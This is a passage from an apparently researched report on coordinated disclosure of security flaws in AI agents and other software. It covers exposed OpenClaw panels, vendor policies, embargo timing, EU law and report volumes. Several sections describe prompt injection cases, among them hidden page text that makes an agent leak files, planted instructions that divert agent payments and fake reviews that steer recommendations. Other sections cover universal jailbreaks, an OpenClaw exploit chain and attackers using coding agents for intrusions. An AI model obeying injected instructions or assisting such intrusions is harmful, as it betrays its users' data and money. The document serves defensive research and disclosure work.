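The sender's reputation may matter, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2016 experiment, coordinators generated 70 report views for the popular websites, 36 of them through a closed community of security professionals. The German response team seemed more willing to help a German university it already knew. Stock and colleagues suspected that trust made the difference, but acknowledged that earlier research had not found this effect.

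Finders can at least make it easy for recipients to verify who they are. *Large scale vulnerability notifications research*, a web page from the German research centre CISPA, explains what the project tests for and how to contact the team or opt out. A cautious recipient can find such a page without clicking a link in the email. The email should be in plain text and give the address, port, problem and remedy.

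### What these results mean for agents run at home

Chen and van der Ham-de Vos collected the results of ten notification campaigns. These seven show how much the outcome depends on the problem and on who sends the warning.

| Year | Problem | Recipients | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Heartbleed, a famous flaw in encryption software | Network operators | 57% |
| 2016 | Exposed industrial equipment, firewall gaps and traffic-flooding risks | Network operators | Up to 18% |
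| 2016 | WordPress and site-specific flaws | Website owners and intermediaries | 25.8% and 12.6% |
| 2018 | WordPress flaws and exposed code repositories | Website owners | 17% and 24% |
| 2019 | Unsafe services on home connections | An internet provider's customers | 86.6% with quarantine, 75.1% with email only |
| 2021 | A privacy setting on websites | Website owners | 76.3% by letter, 33.9% by email |
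| 2024 | Misconfigured servers for connected devices | Server operators | 2.25% |

The percentages include repairs that people would have made anyway. Heartbleed was already in the news when researchers sent their warnings, and Stock and colleagues report that the warnings raised the number of patched servers by about half. Researchers had also left out more than half of the vulnerable machines they found, because the administrators probably couldn't repair them.

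None of these campaigns involved AI agents. The 2024 campaign is probably the closest match for an outsider with a list of addresses, because its researchers also had to rely on WHOIS records to reach the operators of misconfigured servers. Only 2.25% of those servers got safer settings. Most websites in the other studies had domain names, which gave the researchers more ways to find an owner.

The 2019 campaign is the closest match for the people involved. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) worked with an internet provider that quarantined customers with vulnerable devices until they fixed them. A customer in quarantine can't easily miss the warning, and it comes from a company they already pay. But email alone also did far better than in most other campaigns, which suggests the existing relationship mattered more than the quarantine. Some devices may also have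 gone offline without anyone fixing them.

A hosting provider could do something similar for an exposed agent by sending a warning through the customer's account and blocking the panel until the customer responds. The provider should check the finding first, because a false alarm would cut people off from an agent they use. An outside finder can't copy this method and should expect results closer to the lower ones in the table.

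Notifying the owners of exposed agents could work better or worse than notifying the owners of the websites. An open panel may let a stranger read the owner's email, which is a stronger reason to act than an obscure WordPress flaw, and the owner may be able to close the panel by changing one setting. But hobbyists may not understand the warning, and a message about their "exposed AI agent" can look like a scam.

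Email can also fail if an intruder already controls an agent that manages the owner's inbox, because the intruder may be able to delete the warning. A notice in the hosting account or a phone call avoids this. The finder should avoid sending login details or links to the open panel, since emailing them to the wrong person would make the exposure worse.

Anyone who runs a notification campaign for exposed agents should measure it against a comparison group, because so many servers disappear even when nobody warns their owners. But leaving that group without a warning for a month is hard to justify when strangers can read their messages. Researchers could instead warn everyone and choose the channel for each owner at random. This would show which channel works best, but not how many owners would have acted without a warning.

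### When the exposed panel belongs to an attacker

Some exposed agents belong to attackers who use them to break into other systems. In these cases, the victims need to be notified rather than the operator, because a warning would help the operator hide.

In April 2026, incident investigators found an open server with more than 13,000 files from a large hacking operation. According to The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed*, the attacker used OpenClaw and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run and improve a program that searched for vulnerable websites. Logs recorded more than 900 successful break-ins. The attacker had collected tens of thousands of configuration files containing passwords and keys, and keys for AI services were the largest category.

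The investigators notified victims directly, helped some of them assess the damage, and involved the police. They withheld the server's address because anyone who knew it might have downloaded the stolen data. They said they had reached all the major victims and would contact more companies that week, so some smaller victims probably had to wait.

The investigators published their report while they were still sending warnings, which let the companies check that an unexpected message about stolen keys was genuine. The report also alerted the attacker that somebody had found the server, and it included the attacker's Telegram username. In such a case, the finder should agree on the timing of publication with the police, because publishing early could lead the attacker to destroy evidence, while a long delay leaves victims with stolen keys that still work.

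Identifying the victims can require more access than confirming that a panel is open, because their names may appear only in the stolen files. The finder should read just enough to identify each company and the type of data. If there are hundreds of victims, asking the companies that issued the stolen keys to cancel them may be faster than notifying each victim. This stops further use of the keys, but the victims may not learn that an intruder could still be in their systems.

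In another case, reported by Ahmed (2026) in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, the security company SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to two ransomware groups. The servers contained conversations with AI systems, stolen credentials and 46 versions of the programs that lock victims' files.

Often, though, a finder can see only the login page of a hacking tool and can't tell who runs it. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) scanned for 15 tools that let AI agents look for and attack vulnerable systems, and counted about 4,200 exposed copies on 23 November. Security teams use some of these tools to test their own networks with permission, so an exposed copy doesn't necessarily belong to an attacker.

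Shadowserver also saw more than 80 addresses running these tools send traffic to its honeypots between 9 and 23 November. Those addresses are worth investigating first. The rest of the 4,200 could still be used in attacks, since an attacker with a chosen target has no reason to touch a honeypot.

Contacting the maintainer achieves little here, because people can keep using their copies after the original disappears. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the company ThreatBook withdrew one of these tools after attackers abused it, but independent versions stayed available. Another tool, ARTEX, was the most common in Shadowserver's scans. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 exposed ARTEX panels, about 90% of which first appeared after the code was removed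 from GitHub. The total probably includes panels that had since gone offline, because Shadowserver was seeing only about 3,000 a day in November.

Shadowserver sends the addresses to network owners and publishes only totals by country. A company that finds its own testing tool on the list can close its panel. A hosting provider can check whether a customer has permission to run such tests, and can keep records for the police before disconnecting an attacker.

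## Agreeing with a vendor on scope, legal protection and deadline

Someone who finds a flaw in an agent product needs to know whether the vendor will accept a report, whether the testing could lead to a lawsuit, and when to publish. Many vendors answer these questions in a vulnerability disclosure policy, usually a page on their website. Some finders have their own policies, which can conflict with the vendor's.

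### What a disclosure policy contains

Vendors can base their policies on ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard published in 2014 and revised in 2018. It gives guidance on receiving reports from outsiders and publishing advisories. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how vendors investigate and fix reported flaws. Neither sets a universal deadline for publication, so vendors and finders have to agree on one or follow custom.

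A policy's scope lists the products a finder may test and the kinds of flaw the vendor accepts. The policy may also forbid actions such as overloading a service or opening other customers' files, and promise a reply within a certain time. Some vendors pay for reports through a bug bounty programme, and their policies usually explain how they set the reward. A policy may also include a safe harbour and rules on when the finder may publish.

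Many policies leave out scope, legal protection or a deadline. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) collected 168 policies and security contact notices from AI companies and recorded what each contained.

| Part of the policy | Policies that don't mention AI | Policies that mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| Way to submit a report | 100% | 100% |
| Products in scope | 49% | 88% |
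| Flaws the vendor won't accept | 41% | 79% |
| Forbidden actions | 51% | 60% |
| Safe harbour | 18% | 67% |
| Response times | 31% | 65% |
| How the vendor sets rewards | 56% | 69% |
| Rules on publication | 50% | 56% |

Vendors that mention AI have more complete policies in most respects, but almost half of them have no rules on publication. A finder who reports to one of these vendors should propose a publication date in the first message, as the security company Zenity does with every report. Under Zenity's *Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, its researchers also refuse any reporting channel that requires a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which can stop them from publishing even after a fix. Independent finders should check for an NDA requirement before they submit anything, because they may not be able to get out of it later.

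### What AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues sampled 264 distinct vendors from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research company. They looked for each vendor's policy on reporting flaws in security contact files, on bug bounty platforms, through search engines and on the vendor's own site. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 vendors (36%). About 40% paid for reports, 16% had a policy but offered no money, and 8% gave only a contact address.

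The team then searched the policies for AI terms and found them in 48. It extracted 422 passages from these policies and labelled them by topic. To test whether the categories were clear, two researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages. Their agreement was 0.816 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. One of them then labelled the rest. This is a sound way to find out what vendors have written, but it can't show how they treat reports in practice.

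The share of vendors with a channel for AI flaws depends on what counts as one. Although 64% have some way to report a security flaw, only 18% mention AI in their policies. The researchers classed 46 vendors (17%) as open to AI reports, including eight that send them to a separate, unpaid channel. Another seven refuse AI reports. These two groups total 53 vendors, but only 48 policies mention AI, so the boundaries between the categories are slightly unclear.

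Another 115 vendors have a reporting channel but don't mention AI in their policies. Some of them accept AI flaws anyway, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean a vendor will refuse a report. Cursor, one such vendor, makes a coding agent and has patched a flaw that let an attacker run commands through prompt injection.

Among the vendors that do mention AI, acceptance depends heavily on the kind of flaw.

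| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond the user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues report that where prompt injection is mentioned, vendors accept it 71% of the time, but that is only ten mentions in a sample of 264 vendors. Most vendors have not stated a position.

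Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for excluding a flaw, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Others said the problem was hard to reproduce, carried little risk or had no direct fix. Google, for example, excludes jailbreaks partly because each one affects only the user's own session.

The wording of a report can affect whether the vendor accepts it. Suppose hidden text on a web page makes an agent send someone's files to a stranger. The finder could accurately call this either prompt injection or unauthorised access to data. Some vendors exclude prompt injection, but every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted it. The report should therefore start with the access to data and then explain the method.

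Vendors also change their policies often. Piao and colleagues found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025. At that time, OpenAI excluded problems with its models' answers from its bug bounty and directed people to another channel. In March 2026, it opened a public programme for abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026).

The study's account of the early years is less reliable. It dates Asana's acceptance of prompt injection to March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another, but the programmer Simon Willison only coined the term in September 2022. The archived page may have had a misleading date.

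Piao and colleagues, who presented the study at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, also compared the policies with real incidents. They linked 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, to vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents and misinformation another 15%, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports about such content. By contrast, several large vendors paid close attention to model theft and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err), which together accounted for less than 10% of incidents.

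Part of this mismatch arises because the database relies on news reports and public submissions. Journalists can easily see an offensive chatbot answer, but they may never hear about a stolen key that a company quietly replaced. The comparison is therefore good evidence that disclosure policies leave out many harms the public hears about, but weaker evidence that vendors pay too much attention to technical attacks.

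### The dispute over prompt injection

Researchers also disagree about whether to report prompt injection privately. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, a post on the security blog mbgsec, argues that vendors can't fix the weakness because an agent that acts on text can also act on an attacker's text. If a vendor blocks one prompt, somebody will find another, often on the same day, so calling the flaw "fixed" falsely reassures users.

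mbgsec compares these prompts to malware. Researchers don't report each new virus privately to Microsoft. They publish a code that identifies the file, so that everyone can block it, and nobody thinks this has fixed Windows. mbgsec would keep private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's design and show successful prompts openly, so that people can judge the risk before they give an agent access to their accounts.

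The case for private reports comes mainly from work on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to provide help it should refuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They are especially worried about universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. If a researcher published one before the developer blocked it, somebody could use it to get help with a chemical weapon.

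Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no figures for how often such fixes last, but they report that researchers keep finding universal jailbreaks in the newest models, which suggests that many fixes are temporary. A temporary fix can still be useful, because it stops people who can copy a published prompt but couldn't write a new one.

Two experiments help test the claim that nothing can be fixed. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) planted fake reviews accusing tour companies and other businesses of endangering customers. AI models that read the reviews often recommended the attacker's business instead. The attack is closely related to prompt injection, although the reviews contained no instructions to the model.

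The team notified the model providers, four makers of AI browsers and two makers of injection detectors under a 90-day embargo. Each notice included a defence, an instruction for the agent to look for independent support before ruling out a business on safety grounds. In a test of 450 answers from three models, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 68.4% to 3.6%. A private report can therefore include a fix for a whole type of attack, not just one wording of it. But the team didn't test attackers who knew about the defence and spread their story across more accounts. The defence could also make an agent ignore a true warning from a single customer.

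In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, Louck (2026) tested whether a planted instruction could make an agent send a payment to the wrong account. Eight models each faced three versions of the instruction in 180 trials. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the attacker's account every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Because the test used only three fixed wordings, a model that resisted them all might still fail against an attacker who keeps trying new ones.

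Neither side's rule fits every case. If a prompt gets an agent to skip an approval step that its owner switched on, the vendor can repair that step, and the finder should report it privately. If the prompt shows only that hidden text can steer the model, an embargo protects very little, and operators are better off knowing. OpenClaw similarly closes reports of prompt injection that bypasses no other control. There is a strong case for keeping a universal jailbreak for weapons instructions secret, even if the fix won't last, because anyone who copies it can use it immediately.

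### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think researchers have few good ways to report a jailbreak. According to them, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted into their programmes and sign an NDA. Anthropic's terms cover all vulnerabilities, "even resolved ones". It is unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

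Without an agreement, a researcher who reports a flaw may get no substantive reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic response. This is one researcher's experience, but it shows that having an address for reports doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them.

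Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes now:

- limit NDAs to full prompts and harmful answers, so that researchers can describe their work after a fix or a set period, and can tell governments and other affected developers
- publish the criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is, ideally with an independent appeal
- accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm
- share jailbreaks and defences with one another regularly

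They would like an independent organisation to eventually take over much of this work. It would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer under a limited embargo, pay the finders from a shared fund and publish statistics on how long fixes take. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he knows the problem well, but his organisation could benefit from more demand for outside testing.

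Some channels for reporting AI flaws already exist. Anthropic has one for reporting jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model that help with cyberattacks. It doesn't pay, but anyone can use it without an NDA, tell other developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a broader system for reporting "flaws", which include problems such as bias and unsafe advice as well as security vulnerabilities. It recommended a standard report form, common rules for researchers, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared way to send one report to everyone the flaw affects.

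Both proposals call for developers to coordinate, but they address different problems. Longpre and colleagues focus on bringing more kinds of flaw into the reporting system, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave focus on how to handle an especially dangerous kind, including who grades it and whether the finder can ever discuss it. The shared reporting system may be the most useful idea for agent products, because a flaw in an assistant can come from the assistant's own code, the model behind it or an MCP server, and an outsider often can't tell which company should fix it.

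### Whom a safe harbour protects

In a safe harbour, a vendor usually promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules, and gives them the permission to test that computer-access laws often require. It may also waive terms of service that would otherwise forbid the testing.

A vendor can authorise testing only on systems it controls. If a company hosts agents for its customers, its safe harbour can cover a researcher who opens two accounts and tests whether one can read the other's messages. Most vendors' programmes forbid reading a real customer's messages, so the safe harbour normally doesn't cover that. The company also can't authorise testing on the systems of the email provider or model developer that its agents connect to.

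A vendor's promise not to sue protects finders less when the software is self-hosted, because the vendor doesn't own the servers. Even if OpenClaw's maintainers made that promise, the owner of a panel that a finder entered could still sue or complain to the police, and so could the hosting company if the test disrupted its network. The promise would mainly help a finder who tests a private copy, for instance if the software's licence restricts security testing.

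A vendor's safe harbour doesn't bind prosecutors, though they may decide not to pursue someone whose testing the vendor had authorised. It may also carry less weight outside the vendor's own country.

The protection can also depend on the scope. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that looking for harmful answers breaks developers' usage rules, and that a safe harbour may not apply where the developer excludes jailbreaks from its security programme. A finder who isn't sure should ask the vendor in writing before testing. Based on the shares that Piao and colleagues report, roughly 54 of the 264 vendors, or about one in five, have a safe harbour, so finders often have no written promise to rely on.

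### How long the vendor gets

CERT/CC has traditionally published flaws 45 days after the first report, even without a patch, unless there is a good reason to change the date. The better-known 90-day limit comes largely from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Project Zero (2019) explains that for more than a decade its researchers had let vendors choose the date, and that many fixes took over six months and some never came.

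Vendors usually meet Project Zero's 90-day deadline. Of the flaws that the team reported between February 2015 and July 2025, 1,927 were no longer awaiting a decision. Vendors fixed 1,629 of these (about 85%) within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day extension. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch. These figures have no comparison group, so they don't prove that the deadline made vendors work faster. They also come mainly from established software makers, and a volunteer project may not be able to work as quickly.

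Project Zero changed its disclosure rule on 13 November 2026. Its old "90+30" rule gave vendors up to 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 days to install the fix. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028, because AI helps attackers find and use flaws sooner.

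The new rule has three standard exceptions. Project Zero may publish early if others have already revealed the flaw, and will do so if the vendor asks. If attackers are already using the flaw, the team follows a separate Google policy, which Project Zero's *90+30 policy* describes as a seven-day limit. Silvanovich also allows for rare extensions, as with Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that Project Zero kept private for 216 days.

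The three policies below all use the number 90, but they can give users very different amounts of time to install a fix.

| Vendor releases a fix | Project Zero, old rule | Project Zero, current rule | Zenity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 47 | Publishes on day 77 | Publishes on day 90 | May publish on day 47 |
| Day 83 | Publishes on day 113 | Publishes on day 90 | May publish on day 83 |
| Not by day 90 | Publishes on day 90, unless it grants an extension | Publishes on day 90 | May publish on day 90, unless it grants an extension |

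If a maintainer releases a fix on day 83, the current Project Zero rule leaves operators a week to update. A company with automatic updates may manage that, but many people who run their own agents won't, judging by the number of OpenClaw panels that still had old product names in February 2026. A finder who reports a flaw in self-hosted software should therefore agree with the maintainer on two dates, one for releasing the patch and a later one for publishing the technical details.

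Project Zero's argument that publishing an unpatched flaw barely helps attackers is less convincing for exposed agents. It reasons that each of its reports usually describes just one part of a complicated attack. But if a control panel lets strangers in without a login, a description of the flaw may be all an attacker needs. Project Zero also notes that attackers prefer published flaws that take little extra work to exploit, such as design mistakes. When a deadline passes without a patch for such a flaw, the finder could at first publish only a warning to take the panel offline.

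A deadline also can't force a vendor to act. *Reporting Transparency*, Google Project Zero's public list of its reports, included six overdue flaws on 3 November 2026. Five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and the team had reported two of those on 17 March.

### A timetable from July 2026

Louck's study of agent payments shows how a 90-day embargo works with several vendors. Louck, of Ariel University, examined three systems: Coralos, a server that coordinates groups of agents; uAgents, Fetch.ai's toolkit for building agents; and AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents. The paper reports 33 vulnerabilities, one of which combines three others. Louck demonstrated some on running copies of the systems, without moving real money, and established the rest from the code.

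| Day | Date in 2026 | What happened or was due |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 July | Louck notified all three vendors |
| 15 | 21 July | Zenity's policy would have required a second attempt to reach any vendor that had not replied |
| 21 | 27 July | Date of Louck's paper, with Google's refusal recorded and two replies pending |
| 45 | 20 August | CERT/CC's traditional limit would have expired |
| 90 | 4 October | Embargo due to end, with full details to follow |

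Google's reward programme for open-source software declined the AP2 reports. The only reason Louck gives is the programme's tiers, "OT2/OT3". Louck separately filed three advisories on GitHub. A vendor may accept that a flaw exists but not pay for that type of flaw or that product, so a refusal under reward rules doesn't show that the flaws are harmless.

When a vendor tells Project Zero that it won't fix a flaw, the team publishes the details at once, reasoning that the vendor no longer considers it a security problem. Louck instead planned to keep the details of AP2 private until 4 October. This was probably safer, because all three systems had the same kinds of mistake and a full account of one could have helped attackers exploit the others.

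Coralos and Fetch.ai had not replied by the date of the paper. Louck had written to a security address at Fetch.ai but to a general one at Coralos, where a message is easier to overlook. A newer version of Coralos had already fixed one flaw, possibly for reasons unrelated to Louck's report, but ten of the eleven findings remained.

An embargo can also be partial. Three weeks after notifying the vendors, Louck published the product names and versions and explained the main flaws, but withheld the attack code and the flaws' exact locations in the code. All three systems have public source code, so a skilled attacker could probably have found some of the flaws from the descriptions. But operators learned about the risk ten weeks earlier than they otherwise would have. Louck also released a program that blocks many of the attacks without changes to the systems.

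A finder who plans to publish an early paper should tell the vendors beforehand exactly what it will contain, because they may assume that an embargo covers everything. If the finder plans to name their products after three weeks, the vendors need to know that they have three weeks, not 90 days, to prepare advice for operators.

### Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The deadlines described so far are set by custom or private agreement. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, adds legal deadlines for companies that sell hardware or software in the EU. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, including the requirement to have a coordinated disclosure policy. The duty to report certain problems to the authorities began on 11 September 2026 and also covers products that were already on sale.

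A manufacturer that learns attackers are using a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. For a severe incident that affects the product's security, such as a break-in at the company's update server, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

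The reports go through one online platform to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They aren't public, so a manufacturer can file them without ending an embargo. But the manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. That makes it difficult to keep a flaw secret once attackers are using it.

A finder's report alone doesn't start the Act's reporting deadline, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw on a system without its owner's permission. The reporting duty took effect on day 67 of Louck's embargo, but Louck's tests by themselves would not have obliged any of the vendors to report. If a vendor had learned of a real attack through the same flaw after that day, it would have had 24 hours to send the first warning, provided its product fell under the Act.

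An open-source project's duties under the Act depend on who runs it and whether it makes money. Volunteers who write an agent and give it away outside any commercial activity have none. A company that sells a product built on the same code counts as a manufacturer and must report attacks on the product, even if the flaw is in the volunteers' part.

The Act also creates a category for open-source software stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that provide lasting support for free software intended for commercial use but don't sell it as manufacturers. They must report exploited vulnerabilities only to the extent that they take part in development, and severe incidents only if these affect the systems they provide for that work. Authorities can't fine them for breaking the Act. Their reporting duties appear to begin in December 2027, because the article containing those duties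 takes effect with the rest of the law.

Two copies of the same agent can therefore fall under different rules. If attackers exploit a flaw in a version that a company sells, the company should report it to the authorities within a day, but the volunteers who maintain the free version don't have to tell anyone if the same flaw is exploited there. The Act also doesn't require a report from someone who merely runs an agent and leaves its panel open, although data protection law may require a business to report any resulting leak.

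## Handling reports in large numbers and flaws found by AI

A disclosure deadline only works if the maintainer has time to read the report. In the first months of 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers received about a dozen reports a day and rejected more than half as invalid. AI tools have also led to large numbers of reports for much older projects, including the Linux kernel.

### What the 470 OpenClaw advisories count

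The 470 OpenClaw advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues classified averaged about six a day, but the pace was uneven. Researchers filed 73 between 31 January and 16 February 2026, then 150 in the last twelve days of February, while the maintainers were still merging earlier fixes. The remaining 247 came in March and the first half of April.

The credits on the first 73 advisories look more like the work of many people searching independently than the coordinated audit the study describes. AISLE, an AI security company, counted 15 advisories credited to its own researchers, nine to the next most active reporter and 31 to people outside the top six. A maintainer can't easily ask reporters who don't know one another to remove duplicates and agree on a pace, as they could with an audit team.

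The maintainers also had far more than 470 reports to read. In *State of the Claw*, a conference talk in April, Steinberger said that the project had received 1,142 reports and published roughly 469. The second figure nearly matches the study's 470, which suggests that the study counted only published advisories. According to OpenClaw's post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, the project received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April. The maintainers had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, so they had about five reports to read for every two they published.

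Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the advisories by the part of OpenClaw where each flaw lies, then mapped each part to the stages of an attack, from first access to final damage. They added a stage that ordinary break-ins lack, in which the attacker manipulates the model, for instance by prompt injection.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories in the February sample | Advisories by 15 April |
|---|---|---|
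| Gateway's network interface | 40 | 121 |
| Messaging channels | 35 | 119 |
| Rules on which commands may run | 46 | 77 |
| Tools | 40 | 69 |
| Container boundary | 17 | 39 |
| Add-on skills and plugins | 7 | 28 |
| Text the model reads | 5 | 11 |
| Other parts | 0 | 6 |

The gateway, which every other part relies on, also has the most serious advisories, with seven rated critical and 47 rated high. But the counts partly reflect where researchers chose to look. In February the command rules had the most advisories, and the gateway overtook them as more people began looking for flaws.

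The messaging channels came a close second because OpenClaw supports 15 chat platforms and each has its own code for checking senders. Thirteen advisories describe the same mistake in different channels. The code identified allowed senders by display name or username, which other people can adopt, instead of by a permanent account number. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared check would have prevented all 13.

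### Why separate repairs can miss a combined attack

The combined attack that Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed from OpenClaw's patches started with one of the agent's tools, which accepted a gateway address without checking it. An attacker who could influence the tool call could make the agent connect to their own server and send its login token there. With that token, the attacker could change the list of approved commands on the owner's machine and then have the agent run one.

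Each part of the code relied on an assumption that was reasonable by itself, for example that anyone allowed to run commands could also edit the approvals. The researchers argue that fixing such mistakes one layer at a time leaves other combinations possible, because no part of OpenClaw covers the whole path from the model's request to the command. They recommend a single check based on who started a request and what it would do.

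In this case, the separate repairs stopped the attack, since blocking either the token theft or the change to the approvals breaks the sequence. The attack still shows that severity ratings can mislead when maintainers judge each report alone, because a flaw that looks moderate may give an attacker what they need to exploit another. One reconstructed attack can't show how many other combinations remain.

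### How AI changes the flow of reports

AI finds real flaws faster than people fix them. *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Anthropic's own count of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, of which 629 (about 12%) had a confirmed patch. Some of the rest may have been reported only recently or not yet at all, and maintainers may have fixed others without telling the finder.

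Worthless reports have increased too. OpenClaw's maintainers rejected 57% of the reports they received. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical (87%), compared with 54% of the others. Typical rejected reports listed as flaws that the agent runs commands or that someone who already has the login token can misuse it. The maintainers don't say how many of these reports came from AI, and they use their own rules to decide what counts as invalid, so 57% isn't a measure of AI errors.

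Other projects have cut back the ways people can report flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of reports that sounded technical but described nothing exploitable. *The Pulse #161* (Orosz, 2026) lists Node.js, Django and Fastify among the projects restricting or dropping reporting platforms such as HackerOne.

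Several people now often find the same flaw within days of each other. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on the public mailing list oss-security, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba are reported more than once. In the same discussion, Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, described independent groups reporting the same flaw during its embargo. Greg KH (2026), a Linux kernel maintainer, saw duplicates arrive within the few days it takes to merge a fix. According to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*, Linus Torvalds, the kernel's lead maintainer, also had duplicates as a main complaint about its security mailing list.

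The maintainers based these estimates on experience and none published a full count, but they work on different software and describe the same pattern. ROI AI (2026) disputed the pattern because OpenStack, a cloud computing project, had not called any of ROI AI's dozen reports duplicates. ROI AI uses AI to find flaws and wrote to the list from a sales address. Bachmeyer (2026) replied that many projects no longer answer bad AI reports, so the lack of a complaint from OpenStack proves little about whether the reports were duplicates.

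The evidence is weakest on how much faster attackers can now turn a patch into a working attack. A patch shows which lines of code changed, and a language model can help work out what was wrong with the old ones. Bagnall thinks this has made attacks easier to build, but gives no figure for the time saved.

### Can maintainers use AI on a secret flaw?

Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, had started the oss-security discussion on 28 April 2026. Stanley (2026) pointed out that maintainers were using AI services to write fixes and advisories for flaws still under embargo. If the company behind a service trains its models on those conversations, another customer may find the same flaw more easily. Stanley wondered whether to ban AI help on embargoed flaws, or to drop the embargo whenever AI had found the flaw.

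Dahlman (2026) thought leaks through training were too slow to matter much, because the list allows an embargo of at most 14 days and training a large model takes much longer. Dahlman was more worried about the tools around the models, since some coding agents can read files without asking. Stanley passed on similar points from colleagues, who said that new data took about six months to reach a public model and that some business contracts promise to keep a customer's prompts out of training.

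These replies address training, but not the possibility that another person finds the same flaw by asking a similar model the same question, which requires no leak. Dahlman and some of Stanley's colleagues thought cost would limit this, because finding a flaw isn't trivial for others if it cost a developer tens of thousands of dollars. Tarreau (2026), another kernel developer, disagreed, arguing that a determined attacker can run a small model many times, so a larger model mainly saves time.

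Bachmeyer concluded that maintainers should treat every flaw found with a public model as already known. Secrecy slows the repair because fewer people can help and maintainers can't use their usual public testing tools. That delay protects nobody if an attacker may already know about the flaw. In Stanley's project, handling so many private reports at once was also causing accidental leaks.

*Security bugs*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, tells people who find a bug with AI to treat it as public but to send the reproducer (the steps or program that triggers the bug) only to the maintainers. The fix and a short description go on a public list.

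ROI AI objected that publishing reports helps attackers and puts more pressure on maintainers. After OpenStack published one of ROI AI's reports, ROI AI said it would not have sent the report if it had known it would be made public. A project that adopts the kernel's rule should therefore announce it before anyone reports a flaw.

Bagnall's objection matters more for agents that people host themselves. If a patch helps attackers, users need to install it at about the same time, and whether they can depends on how they run the software. Some programs update themselves overnight, while updating a large OpenStack installation can take months of planning. Many OpenClaw operators also update late, so a public fix leaves them exposed to anyone who reads it. Secrecy is still hard to justify when two strangers have reported the same flaw in a week. The maintainers should then release the fix quickly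 and tell operators that it is urgent, without publishing the reproducer.

Stanley eventually decided to avoid embargoes unless they are necessary, and to be careful with shared AI services during an embargo. For a small project, that could mean running a model on its own computer or using a service whose contract forbids training on the project's data, and keeping the agent away from unrelated files.

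### Five proposed answers

| Proposal | Who gains most | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter embargoes | Operators, if attackers may already know the flaw | Small projects that can't finish a fix in time |
| No fixed deadline | Maintainers of software that is hard to repair | Operators, who may stay exposed without knowing |
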